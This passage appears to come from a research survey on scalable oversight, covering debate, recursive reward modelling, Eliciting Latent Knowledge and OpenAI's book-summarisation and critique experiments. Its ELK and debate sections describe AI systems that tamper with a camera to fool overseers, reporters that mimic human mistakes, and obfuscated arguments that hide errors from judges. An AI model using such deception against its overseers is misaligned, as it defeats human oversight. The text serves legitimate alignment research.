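The most general reply is the argument by induction that Leike and colleagues made in 2018. People can check tasks at the lowest level directly, and trustworthy assistants at each level help them train trustworthy assistants for the next. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic described a similar hope that whenever people rely on a system's answer, the support for it should trace back to something that a person fully understood, which would keep the procedure from being circular.

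In mathematics each step of an induction holds without exception, whereas a step in this chain only has to fail occasionally to cause trouble. Suppose that a model summarises a novel in four steps, from pages to scenes, scenes to chapters, chapters to parts, and parts to the whole book. Suppose also that each step has a 10% chance of losing a fact that is vital to the plot. As a toy calculation, with invented rates and independent steps, the fact survives with probability

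0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

If a judge catches and repairs half the losses at each step, the chance of a loss falls to 5% and the fact survives with probability

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

The imperfect judge makes a real improvement, but the final summary still lacks the vital fact almost one time in five. For 99% of final summaries to keep the fact, the judge would have to catch about 97.5% of the losses at every step.

Independence is probably the most generous assumption. For example, a character might pocket a key in the second chapter that explains a murder in the thirtieth. The summary of the second chapter leaves out the key, and a judge who has read only that chapter agrees that the detail is trivial. Nobody has made a mistake by the standard of that step, but the summary of the book cannot explain the murder. Judging chapters more carefully would not help, because the quality of a chapter summary depends on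 the rest of the book. OpenAI's experiment on summarising whole books measured how such errors accumulate in practice.

The lowest level of the chain also needs scrutiny, because Wen and colleagues' raters often approved wrong answers even when they could read the whole passage. A task belongs at that level only if raters judge it correctly under their actual working conditions. Even then, the induction reply shows only that assisted judgment can be better founded than unaided judgment. The size of the improvement depends on error rates, which have to be measured.

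### Confirming a flaw and finding one

A judge does not have to trust an assistant whose claims are easy to check. If the assistant claims that a summary sets a wedding in June but page 212 of the novel sets it in October, the judge can read page 212. The judge then bases the verdict on the novel, so it doesn't matter how the assistant learned to write critiques. A badly trained assistant would waste the judge's time with false alarms, but checking would expose them. This fully answers the circularity objection for specific, checkable flaws.

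When an assistant finds nothing wrong, the judge has no specific passage to check, and the conclusion that the work is good depends on how thoroughly the assistant looked and how fully it reported. Training needs judgments of both good and flawed work, since a model has to learn what to produce as well as what to avoid. An assistant can also mislead with true critiques. If it lists five real flaws in one summary and none of the ten in another, a judge who confirms all five may choose the worse summary. Having a separate assistant argue against each summary reduces this risk, provided that both assistants are equally capable.

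Training can change how easily people can check a model's work. Leike described an experiment at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems whose answers the researchers knew. One model learned to write correct solutions that would convince a small "verifier" model, another learned to write incorrect solutions that would convince it, and the verifier learned to tell them apart. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became faster and more accurate over successive rounds of this training. When the team trained a model only to get the right answer, people became worse at judging its solutions.

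The model's solutions became easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than it could have. The training also needed known answers at every stage. This result suggests that developers can make a model's work easier to check in areas where they already have an independent way to know what is right. The hope is that the model's work will also be easier to check in areas where they don't.

### What people want and what they can measure

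In these procedures, people decide what matters in an answer and check whether the answer gets it right. The circularity objection applies only to the first of these jobs. For example, a tenant who asks for a summary of a lease may want to know about any penalty for leaving early. The tenant decides that the penalty matters, but whether the lease contains one is a matter of fact, and the tenant could easily miss the clause on page 31. An assistant that finds it helps the tenant judge the summary more accurately without replacing the tenant's wishes.

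A human verdict at the end of the process is therefore not a defect in itself, since no one is a better authority on what the person wants from a summary. The problem arises when the same person also has to judge whether the summary provides it. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report on how to get AI systems to reveal what they know, distinguishes what a person should believe about a situation from what they would believe after seeing the available evidence. Developers want to train models on the verdict a person should reach, but they collect the one the person actually gives.

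The two jobs are hard to keep apart in practice. A rater's choice between two summaries reflects both what the rater noticed and what the rater cares about. The raters who split over the wedding post had all read it and differed mainly in what they valued, but the numbers could have looked the same if some of them had missed a sentence. Asking separate questions might help, such as "Does the lease contain a penalty?" and "How serious is it to leave the penalty out?", because researchers can check the first answer against the text.

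Assistants can also influence what people want. If an assistant writes at length about a summary's elegance, the rater may come to value elegance more. It is difficult to tell whether the rater has learned something or yielded to pressure, and checking the summary against the original text would not settle the question.

### Anchors outside the judge

The remaining reply is to test assisted judgments against something the assisted judges do not control, such as experts' verdicts. In a design called sandwiching, researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people work with the model without the experts' involvement, and researchers then use the experts' verdicts to check whether the assistance helped. A later section covers experiments of this kind.

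Some of Leike's doubts about sandwiching in the interview with Filan were practical. Experts make mistakes, and in alignment research they are scarce and expensive, and they disagree about a lot. The people with assistants also need some knowledge of the field. In preliminary trials at OpenAI, people who could not program tried to find faults in code with an assistant's help, but they did not know what to ask it. Sandwiching also cannot be used beyond some level of difficulty, because there are no better-qualified people left to supply the verdicts.

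Feedback based on observed outcomes does not require an expert, since a developer can run a program and see whether it works. But many outcomes are slow, expensive or dangerous to observe. Leike gave the example of deciding whether an AI agent's actions would harm anybody, which people would not want to test by letting the agent carry them out.

Planted flaws avoid some of these limits. A researcher damages a piece of work, perhaps by reversing a condition in a program. The damaged version is almost certainly worse, so the researcher knows which version a good judge should reject, even without knowing how good the original was. But planted flaws may not resemble the ones that models produce unprompted. Leike considers the choice of flaws very important and says it is difficult to make them natural. Two later sections describe experiments that use planted flaws.

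Filan questioned whether planting flaws avoids the circularity. Somebody still has to decide that a planted flaw is a flaw, and a model trained to recognise it may learn only what looks like a flaw. Leike replied that people can check the stated reason why the damaged version is worse. He then withdrew the phrase "ground truth", saying that nothing is truly ground truth but that there are ways to become very confident. The concession seems right, because planted flaws help by replacing a hard human judgment with an easier one that people make more reliably.

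Machine-checked proofs come closest to removing people from the checking. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof so that a computer verifies every step. A model might, for example, write a hundred mathematical manuscripts and supply Lean proofs for half of them.

The two halves would be checked very differently. Lean checks the steps of a formal proof, so their validity does not depend on whether a reader finds them convincing. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript and whether the theorem is worth having. If there is no Lean proof, mathematicians have to read the argument, with or without an assistant, and all the worries about persuasive mistakes apply.

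Each of the four anchors is available only for some tasks. An assistant that helps people find planted bugs in short programs may or may not help them find real bugs in long ones, and anyone who uses it for long programs is generalising from the cases researchers could test. This generalisation isn't circular, but it carries the ordinary risk of inference from a sample, and that risk grows as the new tasks become less like the tested ones.

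### Knowledge that the assistant does not report

Some of the most serious counter-arguments apply even if the assistant is highly capable, because people may be unable to find out what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of the sequences that look good replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering, but a person watching the video cannot see it.

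One remedy is to train part of the model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using simple situations in which people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different "reporters" would answer all the training questions correctly. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out into human terms, while a "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. Their answers differ exactly when people cannot tell what happened and so need help. If the training answers contain human mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

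The same report considers a form of planted flaw in which a trusted person operates the vault, tampers with it in ways that would deceive an onlooker, and records what really happened. This test catches a reporter that imitates the onlooker. A reporter that searches for every trick a person could have devised would pass the test but still miss tampering that exploits physics nobody understands.

Christiano and colleagues then suppose that debate or recursive reward modelling has worked, so that honest AI assistants teach people as much as they can. They think the problem could remain, because training a model to know something may take far less compute than training an assistant to explain it. In their example, a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take much more compute to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold. People with the best assistants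 that are practical to train could therefore still lack knowledge that the vault system uses.

Later proposals have met similar difficulties. One would reward reporters whose answers depend more on the system's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would defeat this proposal by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the explanations that a person would consider possible.

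These arguments concern what could happen and do not show that today's assistants behave like human simulators. The 2021 report rejects a method as soon as its authors can construct one plausible case in which the method fails, without estimating how common such cases are. The danger also varies with the task. If an assistant omits a death from a summary of a novel, a person could find the death in the text and understand it. Tampering in the vault example is worse because people may lack the knowledge to recognise the evidence.

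Leike has argued the other side, making what he called a bold claim that getting models to use their full abilities on a task would go a long way towards solving deception. If bad behaviour is easier to detect than to carry out, a monitor working at full ability should catch a system of similar size. The vault example raises doubt about that condition, because training a monitor to use everything it knows requires reliable labels, and nobody has reliable labels for tampering that no person can recognise.

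### Flaws that nobody can locate

A flaw is easy to check only after somebody has found it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which human debaters argued about physics questions before a human judge. Debaters defending a wrong answer could often build what is called an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error whose location neither debater knew.

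To build an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way, and keeps repeating the step. After enough rounds, either the answer is right or the argument contains false claims strong enough to support it. The debater can do this without knowing which claims are false, and so cannot reveal them.

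Their simplest illustration resembles the prime-number example that critics put to Leike. It uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime, though nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims must be false but can't say which without learning something about the factors. Splitting the range into smaller pieces produces more claims, nearly all of them true.

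The judge has trouble because a sound argument can look the same as a flawed one. In a long proof where every step matters, a dishonest opponent can insist there is an error somewhere without identifying it. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking 20 at random finds the error only 2% of the time. In the RSA-2048 case, a judge might learn to distrust that style of argument, and Barnes and Christiano do not think the case alone would defeat debate. They could not find a similar warning sign in the physics debates. In one honest argument they had partly written out, the largest disagreement over any single step was between about 100% and 96% certainty, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

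They concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to search for a single error, or robust enough to still hold despite a few. They believed that many important decisions have no arguments of either kind.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One model, the prover, divides its case into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, without having to identify the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim, states whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns points in proportion to how far off the estimate was. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the next estimate.

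The estimator can do well by reporting its uncertainty accurately. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is only 10 points too low and the prover gains little.

An honest prover can run into the same difficulty. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one, a dishonest estimator can still rate each at 90% and claim that the argument fails. To be sure of winning, the honest prover needs a "stable" argument. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10, so a 10% error in each can overturn the conclusion completely.

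Arguments that draw on many pieces of evidence are sturdier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Overturning the majority would mean discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A lower ρ reduces the amount of training needed, because the number of debates required before the rewards carry a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of times the argument divides. When d is 3, ρᵈ is 64 for the drug argument and 1,000 for the chain of ten.

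The paper proves that there is an estimator against which a dishonest prover cannot gain much on average, even when the prover's argument is unstable. The proof constructs this estimator from the correct answers, which nobody has in the cases of interest, so ordinary training would have to find it another way. The limit on the estimator's computation also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round. The July 2026 version corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability wrongly.

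This makes debate safer but does not greatly widen the range of claims it can establish. The judge no longer has to tell an obfuscated argument from a delicate true one, because both lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, where a whole proof may depend on a single step, and using their form of debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. They leave open how to handle systematic errors in the underlying human judgments, the problem that gave rise to the circularity objection.

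### Errors that the assistant shares

An assistant can be honest, thorough and easy to check and still overlook a mistake because it would have made the same one. Goel and colleagues measured how often language models err together, using the formula

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version of the measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5 and both are wrong on 12% of questions. When one model checks the other's answers against its own, three times as many mistakes then get through as would if their errors were unrelated. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts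 for each model's confidence.

In one study, nine models marked other models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. After adjustment for differences in accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

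An assistant from another company may still share the mistakes of the model being judged. In a comparison of 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The comparison was correlational, measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and covered models from before February 2025. Its judges were AI systems working alone. People may make different mistakes from the models, which is one reason to keep human judges, provided they check the assistant's advice instead of copying it.

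Shared errors also complicate the use of planted flaws. In the interview with Filan, Leike preferred to have AI systems introduce the flaws, because these would be closer to the mistakes that AI systems make. But a model can deliberately plant only the kinds of flaw it can recognise. If the assistant has the same blind spots as the model that plants the flaws, the test will omit the mistakes that both would miss, and the assistant's score will be too high.

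## Summarising whole books with the help of model-written summaries

OpenAI tested the proposal on novels, which most raters can understand but which are too long to read in full for every judgment. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained two versions of GPT-3, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, to summarise books of any length. Christiano and Leike managed the project. Model-written summaries of parts of a book helped people judge summaries of larger parts, which the team described as a form of recursive reward modelling. Raters did not have to read whole books to give feedback during training, but for the final test raters read 40 books from start to finish.

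### From 200 passages to one summary

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, so a program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter breaks or blank lines where possible. An average book gave about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined neighbouring summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group in at most 192 tokens, which left about 20 summaries. The program joined these in groups of up to eight, and the model summarised each group in at most 384 tokens. A last round produced the summary of the book.

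Wu and colleagues call this structure a tree and each summarising task in it a node. The passages are at height 0, and the summary of the whole book is usually at height 3. A very long book occasionally needs a taller tree.

Each level of summarising compresses the book further, so details that matter later can be lost. Suppose that passage 90 of a detective novel describes a dinner where a doctor mentions that he came on the evening train. The model receives this passage with as many summaries of earlier passages as will fit, which give it some information about who the doctor is. Its summary mentions the train. At height 1, the train is one detail in a text that covers about 7,000 tokens of the novel, including a storm and a proposal of marriage. If the height 1 summary keeps the train, the height 2 summary must also cover events from up to eight times as much of the book, and the height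 3 summary must cover the whole plot. If a 384-token summary were divided equally among all 200 passages, each would get about two tokens. Above height 0 the model works only from summaries, so it cannot recover the train once a summary omits it, even if the murder is later solved because the doctor lied about the train.

### How the model learned at each node

At each node, the team followed the method Stiennon and colleagues had used on Reddit posts, except that the raters wrote the summaries the model first learned to imitate. Raters judged summaries on accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important information. Higher in the tree, they also considered whether a summary described the larger story or just listed events. They judged how well each summary used its length, so that they would not prefer a longer one simply because it contained more.

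The team began with the opening passages of each book, added the first height-1 summary once the passage summaries looked reasonable, and only then trained on the whole tree. A height-1 task takes the model's passage summaries as its input, so starting higher up would have wasted raters' time on poor material. Each round of training also changed the model's summaries, which changed the inputs to every task higher in the tree. Extra training on passages generally improved the ratings of height-1 summaries.

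Each example or comparison concerned a single node, so the team also treated every node as a separate task in reinforcement learning, and no reward passed from one node to another. If the passage summary omits the doctor's train, the book summary cannot explain how the detective caught him, but a poor score for the book summary does not lower the reward for the passage summary. Passing reward down the tree could in principle teach the model to keep such clues, but it would be hard to do because one score for a book gives little information about which of more than 200 summaries was at fault. It would also help only if the book summary's score reflected the book itself, which it did not in this experiment.

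The project did help answer a question Stiennon and colleagues had left open, whether raters would achieve more by writing examples than by making comparisons. When the smaller model summarised opening passages, training on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 written summaries. With twice as much data, the mixture was clearly better than written summaries alone. Raters also took only about a third as long to make a comparison as to write a summary.

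### What the raters checked the summaries against

During training, raters judged each summary only against the text the model had been given to summarise. That text was a passage from the book at the lowest level of the tree, and a series of model-written summaries at every higher level.

| Stage | What the summary covered | What the rater checked it against |
|---|---|---|
| Training, height 0 | A passage of about 600 tokens | The passage |
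| Training, height 1 and above | From about a dozen passages to the whole book | Model-written summaries of the parts |
| Final test | The whole book | The rater's own reading of the book |

Raters were supposed to judge a height-1 summary against its input, the passage summaries, even if they knew the novel. If a passage summary got a fact wrong, such as which train the doctor took, a height-1 summary that repeated the mistake counted as accurate.

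In an appendix, Wu and colleagues say that a rater should ideally judge each summary against the whole stretch of the book that it covers. The rater would use the model's summaries of the parts as help, and could go back to the original text when those summaries were confusing or contradicted one another. The team thought this would be especially attractive if the model could also answer questions about the book. They chose a simpler method because their models could not take in enough text, and because the ideal one would have complicated their software and made the raters' job harder.

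This choice limits what the experiment can show about assisted judgment. In the 2018 proposal, an assistant's report is evidence about the work, and a judge can doubt it. Here the part summaries took the place of the work. OpenAI says in its announcement of the results, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), that it gave people chapter summaries to save them time when judging book summaries. They certainly saved time, but a rater could notice only mistakes that made the part summaries incoherent or inconsistent. A mistake that fitted the rest of the story would pass into the book summary with the rater's approval.

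### The verdicts of people who had read the books

For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two raters read each book and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's on a seven-point scale. Each model wrote three summaries per book, with the text cut in different places, because moving the cuts changed the summaries a good deal.

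Readers gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average for a human-written summary, and more than 15% a score of 5. Most scored lower, and on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human-written ones. Among the models with 175 billion parameters, those trained with reinforcement learning were significantly better than the one trained only to imitate examples.

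The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of two model-written summaries was better. Raters of Reddit summaries agreed slightly less often, so people who know a book can judge summaries of the whole book fairly consistently. The most direct test of the assistance would have been whether raters who saw only the part summaries preferred the same book summaries as the readers did, but the experiment did not measure this.

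Some of the published examples suggest where the two kinds of rater would differ. According to the best human-written summary of *In an Instant*, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In one model-written summary, her friend Mo dies instead, then appears at a wedding. That summary also describes Finn's brother Oz as the brother of Vance, her sister's boyfriend. The readers gave it 2 overall and 1.5 for accuracy. Someone who had not read the book would probably question Mo's appearance at the wedding, but would have no reason to doubt that Oz and Vance were brothers. A summary of *Dear Edward*, a novel about the only survivor of a plane crash, did much better, with 6 overall. Its lowest marks apart from abstraction were for coverage, and it left out the other passengers, whose stories alternate with Edward's.

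Reading a book took more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took over an hour more. Together they took over 50 times as long as one task in the tree. The team estimated that the time needed for 100,000 examples and comparisons in the tree would have yielded summaries of at most 2,000 books. This assumes that a rater reads a book to write one summary. The tree saves less time if the rater instead judges many summaries of the same book. Two model sizes, three training methods and three summaries from each combination make 18 summaries per book. If one reader rates them all, 12 hours of reading comes to 40 minutes per summary. That is still slow, and the feedback would cover far fewer books than the tree's.

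Two automatic tests also gave good results, but they are harder to interpret. On BookSum, a collection of well-known books with published summaries, the larger models' summaries shared more wording with the published ones than earlier systems' summaries did. However, the team could not rule out that GPT-3 had already seen some of this material. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and films, a separate question-answering model got competitive results when given only the summaries, although OpenAI later amended its claim after learning of earlier work with better results. The original GPT-3 nearly matched or beat the best published NarrativeQA scores without any summary, presumably from memory. A summariser built on GPT-3 may have used the same knowledge.

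### Errors above the first level

Whole-book summaries received significantly lower scores than the summaries at any single node. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate on the way up, as in the toy calculation of a fact that has to survive four steps. Their scores confirm that quality falls on the way up, but don't show how much is lost at each step. The standards also differed, because raters in training compared a summary with its input and the readers compared it with the book. Some of the drop therefore comes from mistakes that were already present but that the training raters could not see.

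A passage in *Pride and Prejudice* shows how a mistake can start at the lowest level. A character asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he is asking her to dance, but the model had only the passage and a few earlier summaries, and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater given the same text might well accept this. The mistake then becomes part of the text on which the next level's summary is based.

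Sometimes a summary is faithful to a passage that the book later shows to be misleading. The team's sample summary of the first Harry Potter novel begins by stating that Harry's parents died in a car crash. This is a lie his aunt and uncle tell him, and the novel soon reveals that a wizard murdered them. A higher-level rater could have caught the error if a later summary mentioned the murder, but otherwise the part summaries would have been consistent with one another and still wrong.

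There are also things that no single passage contains. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds up through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary even though the resentment is a major theme. A small experiment of theirs shows how much depends on knowing in advance what matters. They took 100 questions from NarrativeQA and judged that the ordinary book summaries answered only 10 of them correctly. When they gave the model the question at every step of the tree, the final text answered 29. The model could find many more of the relevant facts when it had a reason to keep them. (Both figures are probably too low, since a substantial share of the questions seemed to belong to the wrong book.)

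Feedback from higher in the tree was also disappointing. A model trained only on the opening passages and the first height-1 summary did about as well on whole books as a model trained on the full tree, even though it had never received feedback on a summary of a whole book. The team's last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, so the team used the earlier one for its other results.

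The team had several possible explanations but no firm answer. It had done little tuning of the larger models because of the cost. Only about a third of the training tasks in the full-tree stage were passages, although passages make up the vast majority of the nodes in a real tree. The team could not rule out a bug. It also found that raters agreed less often when they judged the input summaries less coherent. Poor input summaries therefore made the raters less reliable, and these summaries were worst near the top of the tree, where the raters depended on them most.

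Most of the success came from feedback on short texts, which carried over surprisingly well to whole books. The experiment gives much weaker evidence that people can use model-written summaries to make good top-level judgments, because adding those judgments to the training brought no clear improvement. A better-tuned version might have shown a benefit.

### Checking summaries claim by claim

By 2023, GPT-4 could follow the same procedure from written instructions, with no special training. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared it with a second method, in which the model works through the book in order and keeps updating one running summary. They used 100 recent books averaging 190,000 tokens. Four raters marked every place where a summary confused them. They marked 353 places in the summaries built up from parts and 840 in the running summaries. However, the running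 summaries contained more detail, and the raters preferred them in 44% of direct comparisons.

These raters never saw the books. They could notice that one summary seemed to say a man's brother had married the two men's mother, but they would not have noticed if a coherent summary got the plot wrong. Chang and colleagues say that they measured coherence and left accuracy for later work. Their method is much cheaper than employing readers, but like the higher levels of OpenAI's tree, it does not check summaries against the book itself.

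Checking a summary's accuracy is difficult because it takes 12 hours to read the book. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided this by hiring 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 recent novels for pleasure. Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. Readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave their reasons, and quoted the book where they could. They also commented on each summary as a whole. Even without the reading, the work took about 11 hours per book, and it cost $5,200 in total.

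| Model | Tokens of text summarised at once | Claims that readers marked faithful | Summaries that readers criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 65.4% |

All of these models are now old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones, and the comparison between columns is more useful. GPT-4 Turbo took in about fifty times as much text at once as GPT-4, but its summaries were no more faithful, and readers complained about omissions more often. Even Claude 3 Opus, the most accurate model, left out something important in about half of its summaries.

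Only five summaries in the collection consisted entirely of claims that the reader marked faithful. Most summaries contained over 20 claims, so a model can get 90% of its claims right and still make an error in nearly every summary. A single verdict on the whole summary can hide these errors. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined four collections of human verdicts on shorter summaries, where one false sentence is supposed to make the whole summary unfaithful. The human verdicts matched the average quality of the sentences, as rated by five language models, more closely than this strict rule. The researchers also checked by hand and found factual errors in a substantial share of the summaries that people had judged faithful.

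Suppose a summary has 20 sentences and two are false. It fails under the strict rule, but its average is 90%, and a rater may well approve it. These raters had the source available, so missing information does not explain the problem. It affects top-level judgments of any long piece of work, and an assistant could reduce it by presenting the claims one at a time.

Asking people to rate separate qualities also changes the results. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people rated human-written summaries alongside those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on several collections of documents. On a five-point scale, the human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while the GPT and Claude summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. The researchers suggest that this split explains why models often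 seem competitive with people in studies that ask only for an overall preference.

### How well models detect unfaithful claims

Human readers are too expensive for everyday use, so Kim and colleagues also tested whether a language model could do the checking. They used seven of the books, with 654 claims that readers had marked faithful and 69 that they had marked unfaithful. They scored the automatic graders with a measure called F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged claims that really belong to a category, with recall, the share of that category that the grader finds:

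F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best grader was Claude 3 Opus with the entire book as input. Its F1 was 0.96 for faithful claims and 0.58 for unfaithful ones. A grader would score 0.58 if, for example, it flagged 69 claims as unfaithful, was right about 40 of them, and missed 29 other unfaithful claims.

The higher score, 0.96, means very little, because a grader that called every claim faithful would have an F1 of 0.95, from a precision of 654/723 (about 0.90) and a recall of 1. Anyone who uses a model to check summaries needs it to find the errors, which is what the score for unfaithful claims measures.

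Giving the grader less text did not help. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 on unfaithful claims when given the whole book and 0.26 when given only the quotations that human readers had chosen as evidence. The quotations were often too short to understand out of context. Half of the unfaithful claims the team analysed required indirect reasoning to refute, such as working out from several scenes that a character was not under pressure from his father.

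*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder test. People wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books they had read, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024. Each pair had one true claim and one similar false claim about the same event or character. A model received the whole book and one claim at a time, and scored only if it was right about both claims in a pair. GPT-4o did best, with 55.8% of pairs correct, compared with 25% for random guessing. Other readers of six of the books checked 152 of the claims and agreed with 97.4% of the original labels.

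The gap between 97.4% and 55.8% overstates how far GPT-4o trailed the human readers, because the human figure is for single claims. GPT-4o was right on about 77% of single claims, still far below the readers. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may do considerably better.

The models' explanations are more relevant to assisted judgment than their verdicts, since a rater would rely on the explanations. Three of the researchers checked the explanations for books they had read. Even when a model's verdict was correct, its explanation contained an error 17% of the time for Claude 3 Opus, 22% for GPT-4o and 66% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who had helped a character dispose of a body, but supported this with a quotation about one man choking her that did not appear in the book. A rater who could search the text would have caught the error, but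 might then have wrongly rejected the verdict too.

Automatic checkers can also be too strict. *PRELUDE* (2025) tested whether models could tell if new material was consistent with a novel or contradicted it. It found that some models labelled material contradictory because of minor or debatable discrepancies. Training on examples of the task did not improve the results. Such false alarms waste a human judge's time, and after enough of them the judge may start to ignore correct warnings.

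### When the model can take in the whole book

Most novels now fit into a single input, so the length limit that shaped OpenAI's experiment has largely gone. A model can summarise a novel without building a tree of summaries, and a human judge can ask it about any page. This removes the errors that come from summarising summaries, but models still cover books unevenly. Raters in OpenAI's experiment complained that the model concentrated on earlier material, whereas in 2024 Kim and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus overemphasised the ending. Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Attention Flows*, took 150 human-written summaries of novels and summaries of the same novels by nine recent models, and matched their sentences to the chapters they described. The models still emphasised the ends of the books more than people did.

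An assistant with the same tendency would be unlikely to point out that a summary neglects the first half of a novel. The human-written summaries are a reasonable standard because what matters in a story is up to readers.

A model may also write about a famous book partly from memory. Wu and colleagues had already seen signs of this when their model added characters from the main *Hunger Games* books to a summary of a prequel in which they do not appear. When the team changed many of the names in a Harry Potter novel, the model restored the name Voldemort. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compares summaries that models wrote from the full text with summaries they wrote from memory. Having the text helped for most books, but for some the summaries from memory scored higher. An assistant that does well on classics may therefore do less well on a manuscript that nobody has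 discussed online.

For texts that are still too long, or models that handle length badly, adding source text back into the tree of summaries seems to help. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, note that repeated merging can amplify a model's hallucinations. They tried replacing the intermediate summaries with relevant extracts from the source, or using such extracts as evidence to correct the summaries. On legal and narrative texts, with Llama 3.1 models, these methods consistently did better than plain merging. OpenAI's team had wanted a similar arrangement for its raters, but here the source text helped the model write the summary rather than helping a person judge it.

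A reliable human verdict still takes a lot of work, more than most companies would pay for on every training example. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of whether models can detect invented content in summaries of novels, employed 16 specialists in Chinese language and literature. One specialist drafted each reference summary and two more revised it. The people who marked the inventions had no strict time limit, and pairs who disagreed discussed the case until they reached a verdict.

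An assistant that has the whole book could reduce a rater's work by pointing to the relevant page, but whether that is enough depends on the claim. When Karpinska and colleagues had people examine 121 of their pairs, one or two sentences were enough to settle 12% of them, a longer continuous passage was enough for another 40%, and the remaining 48% required reasoning about the whole book. One of the readers for Kim and colleagues described the same difficulty with claims about a novel's style and intent, for which the only accurate citation would have been the entire book.

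## Critiques that help people find flaws in summaries

The year after the book experiment, another team at OpenAI tested whether model-written critiques help raters find flaws in summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) chose texts that raters could read in full, so that the team could compare raters with and without an assistant on the same summaries.

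### One model that answers and criticises

The base task was to summarise one aspect of a text. Raters wrote questions about short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, and summaries that answered them. The team gathered more than 6,000 question-summary pairs on more than 2,000 passages, then trained a single model to do five jobs by imitating what raters had written or decided. The examples in the table come from a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself and is revealed in the last line to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The question is about the story's setting.

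| Job | What the model produces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A summary | The story is set in a medieval kingdom |
| Detect | Yes or no: does the summary contain a flaw? | Yes |
| Critique | One flaw, in words | The summary should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Judge a critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | Yes |
| Refine | A better summary | The story is set in a medieval kingdom in Minecraft |

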